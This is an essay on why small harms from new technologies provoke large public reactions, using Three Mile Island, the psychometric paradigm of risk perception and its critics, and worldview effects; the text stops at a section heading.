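# Why small harms from new technology provoke large public reactions: dread, outrage and the perception of risk

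## What a disproportionate reaction is and how it is judged

One of the oldest puzzles in research on risk perception is the gap between the size of a harm and the size of the public response to it. Some technologies that injure few people meet fierce opposition, face strict new rules and lose investors, while others that kill thousands of people a year draw little comment. Psychologists and sociologists first studied this gap in responses to nuclear power and chemicals, and researchers now study it in responses to self-driving cars and artificial intelligence. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) called it one of the most perplexing problems in risk analysis. One of their main examples was the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

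### The accident and its costs

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to let off the rising pressure but then stuck open. Control-room instruments showed the valve closed, and no gauge showed how much water covered the core, so the operators did not know that coolant was escaping as steam. Worried that another part of the system would overfill, they cut back the emergency water, and the core overheated and partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, ranks the accident in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* as the most serious at any American commercial nuclear plant.

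Very little radiation got out. A federal task group estimated in the NRC's *Population dose and health impact of the accident* that the 2,164,000 people living within 50 miles received an average of about 1.5 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and the natural background in the area gives 100 to 125 a year. The group projected less than one fatal cancer from the accident, in a population where about 325,000 people would die of cancer anyway.

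Later studies fit that estimate. In a 13-year follow-up of people who lived within five miles of the plant, University of Pittsburgh researchers saw no apparent rise in cancer deaths, as EHS Today reported in *No Increase in Cancer Deaths From Three Mile Island Accident* (2000). The state health department kept a register of more than 30,000 residents for 18 years and found no unusual trends, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body with some stake in the answer. These studies rule out a large hidden toll, but no study of this kind could detect a single extra cancer among so many people. The society does accept one detectable effect, psychological stress during and shortly after the accident.

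*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), put the cost of decontaminating and repairing the plant after the accident at $500–600 million. GAO's *Greater Commitment Needed To Solve Continuing Problems at Three Mile Island* (1981) described the plant's owner as close to insolvency, with no funds in place for the cleanup. By then, GAO calculated, customers had paid an extra $202 million for replacement electricity. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for ten months, rewrote the requirements for operator training and plant equipment, and stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Kasperson and colleagues also list reduced operation of reactors worldwide and stronger public opposition among the consequences, and they suspect that the accident may even have raised concern about chemical plants and genetic engineering.

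Some of this money would have been spent even if nobody had been frightened, because a wrecked reactor is expensive to clean up and its output has to be replaced. Comparing the full cost of Three Mile Island with its lack of deaths mixes up the large property damage with the response of regulators, voters and investors, and only the response needs a psychological or social explanation.

### How much of the nuclear decline the accident caused

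Orders for new American reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, though popular histories often mistakenly date the end of reactor building to that morning. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), US utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 in the next four years combined. They ordered none from 1979 to 1982. Utilities began cancelling reactors in 1972 and had abandoned 100 by the end of 1982, 52 of them before 1979.

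The reason utilities gave most often was that demand for electricity had fallen short of their forecasts. Until 1972, planners expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more. After the 1973 oil embargo they kept lowering that figure, and by the early 1980s regional forecasts ranged from 1.8% to 4.2%. The Energy Information Administration cautions that the reason cited is not always the real one, but in this case the industry's own forecasts support the utilities' explanation. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) lists slower demand growth first among five causes and doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power fourth.

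Hultman and Koomey (2013) extend the count to 2010 and find that 40% of all US reactor cancellations came before the accident. Their share is lower than 52 in 100 because their total includes more cancellations. In an earlier article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), they point to interest rates that peaked near 20% and a large surplus of generating capacity. They also note that reactor costs rose and schedules slipped in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

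Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They estimate that the United States could have had about 200 more reactors today without the Three Mile Island accident. To get this figure, they use a synthetic control, which combines data from other countries into an artificial "United States" and compares it with the real one after the accident. They also count 32 reactors that utilities cancelled in the middle of construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with 3 before the accident.

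The second figure also has a more ordinary explanation. The Energy Information Administration's tables show that by 1980 utilities had already cancelled the orders that existed only on paper, so any later cancellation had to involve a project that was further along. The figure of 200 has a similar weakness. A synthetic control attributes to the accident the effects of anything else that set the United States apart from the comparison countries after 1979, including the surplus capacity and a 1978 law that opened power generation to competition.

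Public opinion also turned against nuclear power throughout the 1970s, and 63% of the public opposed it by 1980, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). California had barred most new nuclear sites in 1976. The accident most plausibly deepened a decline already well under way and made half-built plants slower and more expensive to finish. Exactly how much of the decline it caused is probably unknowable, as Koomey and Hultman concede.

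### Hazards, rates and victims

A hazard is anything capable of doing harm: a reactor core, a car at speed, a gas seeping into a cellar. Expected harm is a number attached to the hazard. It is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by the size of that harm, summed over all the possibilities:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Suppose one plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another plant kills one worker every ten years. Both have an expected harm of 0.1 deaths a year. Someone who judges only by expected harm must consider the two plants equally bad, but most people prefer one to the other.

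A rate is a count of harms divided by some measure of exposure, and the choice of that measure, the denominator, can completely change how large a risk seems. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* describes how the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff illustrated this with driving. The chance of dying on any one car trip is about one in 4 million, which sounds negligible. But Americans make some 50,000 trips in a lifetime, and about one person in 140 dies in a car accident. (The figures are rough, since 50,000 trips at one in 4 million each would give one in 80.) Slovic thought that drivers who had the lifetime figure in mind might be more willing to wear a seat belt. Neither denominator is the correct one, though a legislator has no reason to think per trip, as someone deciding whether to drive tonight might.

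Attributable harm is harm that someone can trace to a particular product, act or firm. The projected cancer at Three Mile Island would not have been attributable even if it had occurred, because no doctor could have distinguished it from the other 325,000. Its victim would have been a statistical victim, one of an expected number of people whom nobody can identify. An identified victim is a particular known person. The two deaths are equally real and differ in whether other people know who the victim is.

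These concepts differ most clearly when a technology replaces something more dangerous. In an imaginary region, human drivers cover 10 billion miles a year and kill 100 people. An automated system then takes over all the driving. It prevents 80 of those deaths but not the other 20. It also kills 10 people who would otherwise have lived, by making mistakes that a person would not have made. The yearly toll falls from 100 to 30, or from 10 deaths per billion miles to 3.

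The 80 people whom the system saved got home as usual and don't know they were saved, so no reporter can interview them. The 30 people who died can all be named, and a machine was driving in every case. Deaths attributable to automated driving have therefore risen from zero to 30 in the same year that total deaths fell by 70. Investigators may be able to show that a human would have avoided some of the crashes, but they will never be able to identify the people the system saved.

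Judging the system is harder still early on, because any verdict rests on very few deaths. Over its first 100 million miles, the system would be expected to cause 0.3 deaths, compared with one for human drivers. It has about a one-in-four chance of killing someone in that distance. If it kills one person, its death rate so far will equal the human rate, although its true rate is less than a third as high. A record of no deaths would also be weak evidence that the system is safer, since human drivers would have more than a one-in-three chance of covering the same distance without a death.

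### Four things called "reaction"

Like "risk", the word "reaction" has several meanings. It can mean the worry people report to pollsters, or personal avoidance, such as refusing a ride, giving up beef or moving house. Politicians and regulators react with bans, inspections and licensing rules. In markets, customers, lenders or investors react by withdrawing their money.

All of these were present in some form at Three Mile Island, but their causes and timing differed. Worry was rising before the accident. Avoidance was difficult, because a household can refuse a taxi more easily than electricity from one particular reactor. Regulators responded quickly, and much of their response became permanent. The loss of investment had started years earlier, for the reasons that utilities gave about demand and finance.

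The station's later history separates them further. Its undamaged first reactor ran until 2019. Like two other plants that their owners now hope to reopen, it closed largely because its power was too expensive, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Demand from data centres has since changed the economics, and the federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart the three. In September 2026 the NRC found that the restart at Three Mile Island would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Two months earlier, *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (The Express, 2026) described continuing local unease, while officials said that the reactor was on course to produce power by the middle of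 2027.

Surveys and laboratory experiments usually measure stated worry. Researchers need further evidence to show that this worry leads riders to abandon a taxi service or legislators to pass a law.

### Choosing a yardstick

A reaction is disproportionate if it exceeds what the harm warrants, and people usually measure the harm in expected deaths. By that measure, the reaction to Three Mile Island looks clearly disproportionate. The accident was projected to cause less than one death, but it led to a ten-month halt in licensing and a national overhaul of the rules.

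A fair test compares the cost of the new rules with the deaths they could be expected to prevent, not with the harm the accident had already done. The rules, including the retraining of reactor operators, were meant to prevent another accident. The accident showed that a stuck valve and a misleading instrument could lead a trained crew to uncover the core, which was new evidence about how likely another one was. The NRC maintains that the changes made reactors significantly safer. Koomey and Hultman agree that some tightening was justified, and allow that regulators may have gone too far in places. None of them estimates the lives saved per dollar, and without that estimate the charge that regulators overreacted remains unproven, however small the radiation dose was.

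Researchers also disagree about whether deaths are the right unit. Kasperson and colleagues call the technical concept of risk "too narrow and ambiguous" to be the crucial yardstick for policy. People also care whether they chose a risk, whether they can control it, who bears it and whether it could end in catastrophe, and multiplying probability by magnitude leaves most of this out. Whether such concerns are good reasons or only feelings is itself disputed. Kasperson and colleagues even deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort. Taken literally, this would mean that no reaction could be too strong or too weak, yet the same article describes "relatively minor" risks that cause great concern and serious ones that people neglect. In practice, they judge which risks are minor or serious by expert assessment of physical harm.

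The neglected risks deserve as much attention as the feared ones. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon (a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses), smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (potent carcinogens found in peanut butter). They use the term social attenuation for the weakening of concern as information about a risk passes through society. They consider some attenuation indispensable, because nobody could get through a day while attending to every danger. It can also leave people unprotected. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Slovic reviewed, adds fine-particle air pollution, which people fear little given the harm scientists say it does.

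The same list includes a poll from 2000 on mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle that can pass to people who eat beef. In Germany, where the disease had just appeared in a handful of cows, 85% of the public thought it a serious threat to public health, compared with 40% in Britain, where it had killed more than 100 people. The two publics are unlikely both to have judged the danger accurately, but the poll doesn't show which was more mistaken. The Germans may have been overreacting to a few sick animals, or the British, after 14 years, may have grown too used to a disease that was still killing people.

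## How perceived risk is measured: dread, novelty and the psychometric paradigm

Because the polls on mad cow disease consisted of one question about one disease, they show how many people were worried but not which features of the danger worried them, and they can't be used to compare beef with reactors or cars. In the 1970s psychologists began to measure perceived risk, meaning how risky people say an activity or technology is, for dozens of hazards at once. They were reacting to an engineer, Chauncey Starr, who believed he could work out how much risk the public accepts without asking people.

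### Reading preferences from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr assumed that society had already found, by trial and error, a nearly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. If so, ordinary statistics on deaths and money should reveal how much risk people accept for a given benefit, which is why the approach is called revealed preferences. Starr estimated a death rate and a money benefit for each of several activities and plotted one against the other.

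Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list Starr's three main results. People seemed to accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. The thousandfold figure became the best known of the three. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, illustrate it with skiing as a voluntary risk and food preservatives as an involuntary one.

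Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his laws. His involuntary curve was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had no benefit figure for natural hazards, so its position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without that point, the best-fitting curve for involuntary risks rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while the curve for voluntary risks rose with the power 1.8. The curves therefore cross, and the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit at which it is measured. For this reason, Otway and Cohen called any single value for that ratio speculative.

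The benefit figures were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by assigning it a share of national income proportional to its share of energy use. The output of the utility industry suggested a figure nearer $100. Under Starr's cube law, a tenfold error in the benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap he reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

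Starr's classification also departs from the ordinary meaning of "involuntary", since it counts driving a car as involuntary. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, makes a similar complaint about passengers on a car ferry, who are hardly there against their will. Sjöberg calls Starr's article a "good bad" paper because its obvious faults provoked others to do better.

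One fault lay in the method itself. Accident records show the risks people ran, but not how large they thought those risks were. Someone who took up smoking in 1930, before its link to lung cancer was widely known, revealed very little about how much risk of the disease he was prepared to accept. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control play an important part in what people tolerate. Later work supports that view, but not the figure of 1,000.

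### Thirty activities and nine scales

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues gave questionnaires to members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and to their husbands. The study founded the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the few factors that summarise the ratings. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 for *What makes risk acceptable* (2016), using the same 30 activities and nearly the same instructions, but with a web page instead of index cards.

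The 30 activities and technologies included handguns, nuclear power, smoking, surgery, skiing, vaccinations and food colouring. In the first task, one group of participants considered only the risk of dying, and another considered only the benefits to society. Each person ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky as the lowest got 20. The instructions called this "a difficult, if not impossible, task" and compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power or highway safety, which people also do without having all the facts.

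Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each activity was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. Anyone who answered "too high" also wrote down how many times safer the activity would have to become. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where further safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity.

The last task used nine seven-point scales, each for a different quality of the risk. The table gives the average 2013 ratings for motor vehicles and nuclear power.

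| Quality | 1 means | 7 means | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 3.04 | 5.08 |
| Timing of death or injury | immediate | delayed | 2.23 | 4.39 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 2.14 | 3.59 |
| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 2.15 | 2.47 |
| Control by skill or care | uncontrollable | controllable | 4.41 | 2.19 |
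| Newness | new | old | 5.70 | 3.73 |
| Deaths per event | one at a time | large numbers at once | 4.10 | 5.97 |
| Dread | people think about it calmly | gut-level dread | 2.56 | 5.28 |
| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 4.68 | 5.71 |

The two technologies differ more in dread than in any other quality. Participants thought science understands both about equally well. They placed driving on the voluntary side of the scale, although Starr had classed it as an involuntary risk.

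### From nine scales to two factors

Averaging each scale over the participants gives a table with 30 rows, one per hazard, and nine columns, one per scale. Many of the columns contain nearly the same information. A correlation of 1 means two columns rise and fall in perfect step, 0 means they have no such relation, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls. In 2013 the correlation between the two knowledge scales was 0.85. The correlation between dread and severity was 0.75, so the hazards people dreaded were mostly those whose mishaps they thought fatal.

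Factor analysis replaces overlapping columns with a few weighted sums, called factors. A computer chooses the weights of the first factor so that it reproduces as much of the variation in all nine columns as possible. It then finds a second factor, uncorrelated with the first, that reproduces as much of the remaining variation as possible. A scale's correlation with a factor is called its loading, and the square of the loading is the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for.

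In 2013, the scale "known to those exposed" had a loading of 0.98 on the first factor, which therefore accounted for 96% (0.98²) of the variation in that scale's ratings. The squared loadings of all nine scales on this factor add up to 4.23 out of a possible 9, so it accounted for 47% of the total variation. The second factor accounted for another 37%, so together the two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales. In 1978, the first factor accounted for 59% and the second for 21%.

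Researchers choose the names of the factors that a factor analysis produces. In 1978 Fischhoff and colleagues called their first factor "technological risk" and their second "severity". Fatal consequences dominated severity, with a loading of 0.91. Gut-level dread loaded on both factors, at 0.67 on technological risk and 0.60 on severity, while lack of control and involuntariness belonged mainly to technological risk. The same researchers later used more scales and more hazards, and arrived at the pair of factors that textbooks now give. Dread risk combines gut-level dread, lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal outcomes and unfair distribution. Unknown risk combines newness, invisibility, delayed effects and poor understanding by science or by those exposed. The 2013 loadings look more like this later pair than like the 1978 factors, because control and, to a large extent, voluntariness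 had moved to the second factor.

The name "dread risk" can mislead, because only one of the scales that make up the factor measures a feeling. On the others, people judge properties of the hazard, such as whether it kills many people at once. A hazard could therefore score fairly high on dread risk without frightening anybody very much. If a study finds that dread risk predicts opposition to a technology, this is weaker evidence that emotion drives that opposition than the name suggests.

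### Eighty-one hazards, and the experts

The best-known version of the map appeared in Slovic's article *Perception of Risk* (1987), which placed 81 hazards according to ratings on 18 qualities. The added qualities included fairness, danger to future generations and how easily someone could reduce the risk. Radioactive waste, nuclear reactors and DNA technology scored high on both factors. Nerve gas, dams and commercial aviation aroused dread but seemed well understood, while microwave ovens, water chlorination and antibiotics seemed poorly understood but not dreadful. Cars, bicycles and power mowers scored low on both. Several studies also found a third factor, which reflected the number of people exposed. Dividing nuclear power into separate hazards, such as uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents, hardly changed the pattern.

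A hazard's score on the dread factor best predicted lay opinion. The higher the score, the riskier laypeople thought the hazard was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Accidents involving hazards high on both factors had the most signal potential, meaning that people took them as warnings of worse accidents to come.

Experts' risk ratings were much less closely related to the activities' positions on the map. Slovic and colleagues compared how four groups ranked the 30 activities, from 1 (riskiest) to 30 (least risky). The Active Club in the table was an organisation of business and professional people.

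| Activity | League of Women Voters | College students | Active Club | Risk experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

People usually cite this table for its first row, where a lay group ranked nuclear power 1 and experts ranked it 20. Two lay groups also differed by seven places in that row, so the public did not agree that nuclear power was the greatest risk. All the groups ranked driving and smoking similarly. Experts ranked X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than any of the lay groups did.

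The experts' order closely followed technical estimates of deaths per year. Slovic and colleagues asked laypeople to estimate yearly deaths too. These estimates somewhat resembled the technical figures, but laypeople's ratings of "risk" departed even from their own estimates. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what should count as risk, which is a little surprising because the instructions had told participants to consider the risk of dying. Perhaps laypeople were thinking of the deaths a reactor could cause in a disastrous year, while the experts were thinking of an average one.

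The expert column is the weakest part of the table. Sjöberg points out that it came from a very small group of professional risk assessors, who rated everything from spray cans to mountain climbing and can't have been specialists in all of it. He and others later studied specialists and got different results. Nuclear engineers rated the risk of nuclear power far lower than the public did, but they rated radon, another source of radiation, about as the public did. Food specialists disagreed with the public about some food risks but agreed about those outside their own responsibility. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg concludes that experts perceive risk much as everyone else does, except where they are responsible for managing it. Either better knowledge or a professional stake in the answer would produce that pattern.

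### How much risk people would accept

The second task, with its "times safer" answers, gives each activity an adjustment factor. A factor above 1 means that the risk should fall, and a factor below 1 means that it could rise. Fischhoff and colleagues used it to calculate acceptable risk, the level at which people say no further reduction is needed:

acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor

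In the 2013 replication, participants who had rated risks gave motor vehicles a perceived risk of 50 and an adjustment factor of 7.9, meaning they wanted driving to become almost eight times safer. Dividing the perceived risk by the factor gives an acceptable risk of about 6.3. They rated nuclear power riskier, at 64, but wanted it to become only 2.5 times safer, which gives an acceptable risk of about 25.5 (the published numbers are rounded). Participants who had started by rating benefits also wanted a larger safety improvement for motor vehicles, with a factor of 4.7 compared with 2.7 for nuclear power.

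That result does not fit well with the idea that the public accepts the risks of cars but not those of reactors. It makes sense in terms of expected harm, because driving kills tens of thousands of Americans every year. The adjustment factors for other activities are harder to defend. Skiing and police work would each have to become 12 times safer, while handguns, which had the highest perceived risk at 77, would need almost no change and smoking would need none.

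The averages may depend on a few extreme answers. Fox-Glassman and Weber used geometric means, which limit the effect of any one huge number, but each factor in the risk group is based on only 33 people's answers. Two-thirds of all the judgements in the study were "acceptable", which counts as 1. If half of the 33 had found driving acceptable, the average could have reached 7.9 only if the other half had asked for driving to be about 62 times safer. Probably no one has a settled opinion that precise. The question also mixes the size of a risk with the cost of reducing it and with views about who has the right to restrict what. Someone may think handguns extremely dangerous and still oppose new limits on them.

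### What the replication did and did not confirm

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. Among the 75 who remained, 33 rated risks and 42 rated benefits. These 75 people were more varied than the members of one civic organisation in one state, but 52% were Democrats, compared with 31% of the country.

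The rankings of the 30 activities changed little between 1978 and 2013, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two factors were again enough to summarise the nine scales. This stability is the best evidence that the method measures something real, because the media, the technologies and the participants had all changed so much.

Several relationships between the measures had disappeared by 2013. In 1978, people most wanted to reduce the risk of the activities they perceived as riskiest, with a correlation of 0.66 among those who had rated risks and 0.75 among those who had rated benefits. In 2013 those correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 activities. The modest tendency in 1978 to accept more risk from more beneficial activities was also gone. Participants were more content with existing levels of safety, wanting more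 in 26% of their judgements, compared with 50% in 1978. They may have been right, because regulation and better engineering had made many of the activities safer.

The findings on novelty also differ from what the theory predicts. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used the two factors to predict perceived risk, higher dread scores went with more perceived risk, but higher scores on the unknown factor went with less, and the two effects were about equally strong. The activities that seemed riskiest were mostly old and familiar ones, such as handguns, smoking, fire fighting and driving. Nuclear power was an extreme case on the unknown factor in 1978. By 2013 it seemed better understood and had dropped to tenth of 30 on that factor, but it still had the second-highest perceived risk.

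The evidence on novelty is mixed. In a second analysis, with all nine scales as separate predictors, newer activities seemed riskier once the other eight qualities were held constant. Unexpectedly, activities that people could control also seemed riskier, while dread and severity no longer made a reliable difference. With nine overlapping predictors and only 30 activities, such coefficients can easily change sign from one sample to the next, and the simple correlations of dread and severity with perceived risk remained strong. Sjöberg's *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm*, which reviews several decades of studies, also concludes that novelty matters little.

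### Averages and individuals

Almost all the correlations so far compare average ratings across hazards. Such a correlation can be high even if the same quality explains little of why one person is more worried than another. The best-known attack on the psychometric paradigm starts from this problem. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (1996) calculated that the paradigm's dimensions explain only about 20% of the variance (a measure of how widely ratings are spread) in perceived risk. He called the much higher figures in the earlier literature a "statistical illusion" produced by analysing means.

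An invented example shows how much averaging can raise the share of variance that dread explains. Suppose each risk rating is the sum of a part shared by all raters, which depends only on how dreadful the hazard is, and a personal part, which differs from one rater to the next. If the shared part has a variance of 1 across hazards and the personal part has a variance of 4, dread explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of 33 people cancels out most of the personal differences, shrinking their variance to 4/33, or about 0.12. Dread then explains 1/1.12, or 89%, of the variance in the averages, even though the individual ratings have not changed.

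Slovic and colleagues had found a similar drop in their own data from 95 laypeople. Dread had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived risk when they compared average ratings across 30 hazards. They then tested, one hazard at a time, whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier, and the mean correlation was 0.19. The correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.26 for severity and from 0.30 to 0.11 for catastrophic potential. Squaring the correlations for dread gives explained variance of 46% and 4%. Even for nuclear power, on which opinions differed widely, the correlation for dread was only 0.24.

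These two analyses differ in what they compare as well as in whether they average. The first compares hazards to explain why some seem riskier than others, and the second compares people to explain why some find a given hazard riskier than others do. Bronfman and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences with a survey in Santiago, Chile (*Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm*, 2007). Stopping the averaging and comparing people instead of hazards each reduced how much the dimensions explained, by about the same amount. Sjöberg was therefore right that averaging makes the theory look stronger, but part of the low figure in studies of individuals comes from comparing people instead of hazards. In *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards* (2005), Siegrist, Keller and Kiers analysed people, hazards and scales together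 without averaging over anyone, and found considerable differences between individuals.

Slovic and colleagues defend their use of averages by saying that the research began as an attempt to explain why society treats some hazards differently from others, and an average per hazard suits that purpose. They also give three reasons why correlations between individuals come out low even if the theory is true. First, people make careless mistakes, which averaging removes. Second, some people like extreme numbers and others avoid them, whatever they believe. Third, when everyone agrees, the ratings don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. If all participants give nuclear power the top score for dread, dread cannot explain the differences between them, however much it matters to each one.

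Slovic and colleagues cite a survey by Gardner and colleagues (1982) designed to avoid this last problem. Its 367 respondents included Sierra Club members, students, car-wash attendants, Rotary Club members and nuclear engineers. For nuclear power, the survey reproduced many of the familiar relationships among individuals. But recruiting environmentalists and nuclear engineers for the same sample guarantees wide disagreement, which raises correlations. A sample of ordinary residents would probably have shown weaker correlations. Slovic and colleagues claim only "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

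The map of hazards is therefore somewhat useful to a government for predicting which of several technologies will meet resistance, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a particular person will object.

### Causes, wording and order

Correlations also don't show whether dread causes perceived risk or the reverse. The usual account is that people see a technology as risky because they dread it. Sjöberg thinks it more likely that they dread it because they have already concluded that it is risky, and he complains that the psychometric researchers never faced this problem. None of the rating studies described so far can settle the question, because that would take an experiment that changes people's feelings without changing the facts.

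Sjöberg's own proposals have the same problem. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (Sjöberg, 2000) offers a rival explanation, the belief that a technology interferes with nature. That belief predicted the perceived risk of nuclear waste, and of a disaster like the one at Chernobyl, much better than the traditional dimensions did, and it left them with little or nothing to explain. In the 1996 article, attitude to the technology, general sensitivity to risk and one more specific risk judgement together explained well over 60% of the variance in the perceived risk of nuclear waste among a representative sample of Swedes. But a predictor does better the more closely it restates the opinion it is supposed to explain, and a person who dislikes nuclear power will tend to call it unnatural, bad and risky in the same questionnaire.

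The choice of scales also shapes the results. Slovic and colleagues report a study by Johnson and Tversky in which participants judged the similarity of pairs of hazards directly, without a list of qualities. They judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard scales were very different. In another study, Earle and Lindell let people describe industrial hazards in their own words. Nobody mentioned future generations, a concern that appears in factor studies because researchers ask about it. The factors summarise how people answer researchers' questions, which may differ from how they think about hazards in everyday life.

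Survey questions can also be ambiguous about whose risk participants are rating. Most people rate a risk to others as larger than the same risk to themselves. According to Sjöberg, the gap is wide for smoking and drinking, where people believe they are in control, and narrow for nuclear power. If the question doesn't specify, people seem to rate the risk to others. For technological and environmental hazards, however, their ratings of the risk to themselves better predict how much government action they want. A survey that doesn't specify may therefore measure the less politically relevant rating.

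Even the order of the questions affects how people rate risk. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, randomised the order for 1,352 people. They used a recent scale with separate questions about feelings, severity, the chance of exposure and the chance of harm once exposed, plus a general question about how risky the hazard is. When the general question came last, people's answers to it moved towards the specific answers they had just given. Ratings of severity and feeling moved towards earlier answers about probability, but answers about probability did not change with question order. Severity ratings also moved towards ratings of feeling when the questions about feeling came first. Meier and Song had expected question order to affect analytical thinkers less, but their answers to the general question shifted more than other people's.

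The 1978 study avoids part of this problem because participants rated overall risk before they saw any of the nine scales. But the scales came in a fixed order, and the last three were catastrophic potential, dread and severity, which form the core of the dread factor. Their position could explain some of the correlation between them. The effect is probably smaller than in Meier and Song's experiment, since participants rated all 30 activities on one scale before moving to the next and would have had trouble remembering their previous rating of each activity.

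### Worldview, sex and politics

The qualities of a hazard explain little about why individuals disagree, so something about the individuals must explain more. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people select which dangers to worry about in ways that support the kind of society they want to live in. People who distrust markets and hierarchies are ready to believe that industry is poisoning them, and people who value order worry more about crime and deviance. Douglas and Wildavsky criticised the psychometric studies for leaving out these social processes.

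Early questionnaire studies gave the theory little support. Sjöberg's 1996 article estimates that it explains about 5% of the variance. He argues that its supporters mistook statistical significance for importance, since even a tiny effect will be significant in a large survey.

Women rate most hazards as riskier than men do, a difference that turned out to be linked to worldview. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, found that white men in the United States differed from everyone else, including non-white men. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who gave extremely low risk ratings. This group was better educated, richer, more conservative and more trusting of authorities than other people. A biological difference between the sexes would not produce this pattern. It fits better with the idea that people find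 a technology less threatening when they benefit from it or have a good deal of influence over it.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues revived Douglas and Wildavsky's theory under the name cultural cognition. They place people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), a study of 1,800 Americans, they found that white men's low ratings of environmental risk came mainly from those with hierarchical and individualist views. They explain this by arguing that people resist evidence of danger when it threatens activities that give them standing in their own group.

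Kahan's findings and Sjöberg's 5% conflict less than they seem to. An explained variance of 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which is too weak to predict any one person's view well but can still produce a visible gap between groups at opposite ends of a scale. Kahan also worked mostly on issues that already divided American political parties, such as guns and climate change, where worldview should matter more than it does for bicycles or food colouring. His surveys are correlational, and worldview overlaps so much with party and ideology that it's hard to tell how much worldview explains beyond them.

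Better knowledge of science does not close these gaps. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested the science literacy and numeracy of 1,540 Americans for *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*. The people with the highest scores were the furthest apart, though they should have agreed most if disagreement came from ignorance. Egalitarian communitarians with higher literacy were slightly more concerned about climate change than those with lower literacy, while hierarchical individualists with higher literacy were less concerned.

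## How feeling displaces probability

Worldview and politics help explain why people disagree about a hazard, but not how any one person forms an opinion. In the usual psychological account, people recall examples of a harm, the examples evoke a good or bad feeling, and the feeling leads them to neglect how likely the harm is. Each step in this account rests on a few famous experiments, some of which have held up much better than others.

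### What comes to mind

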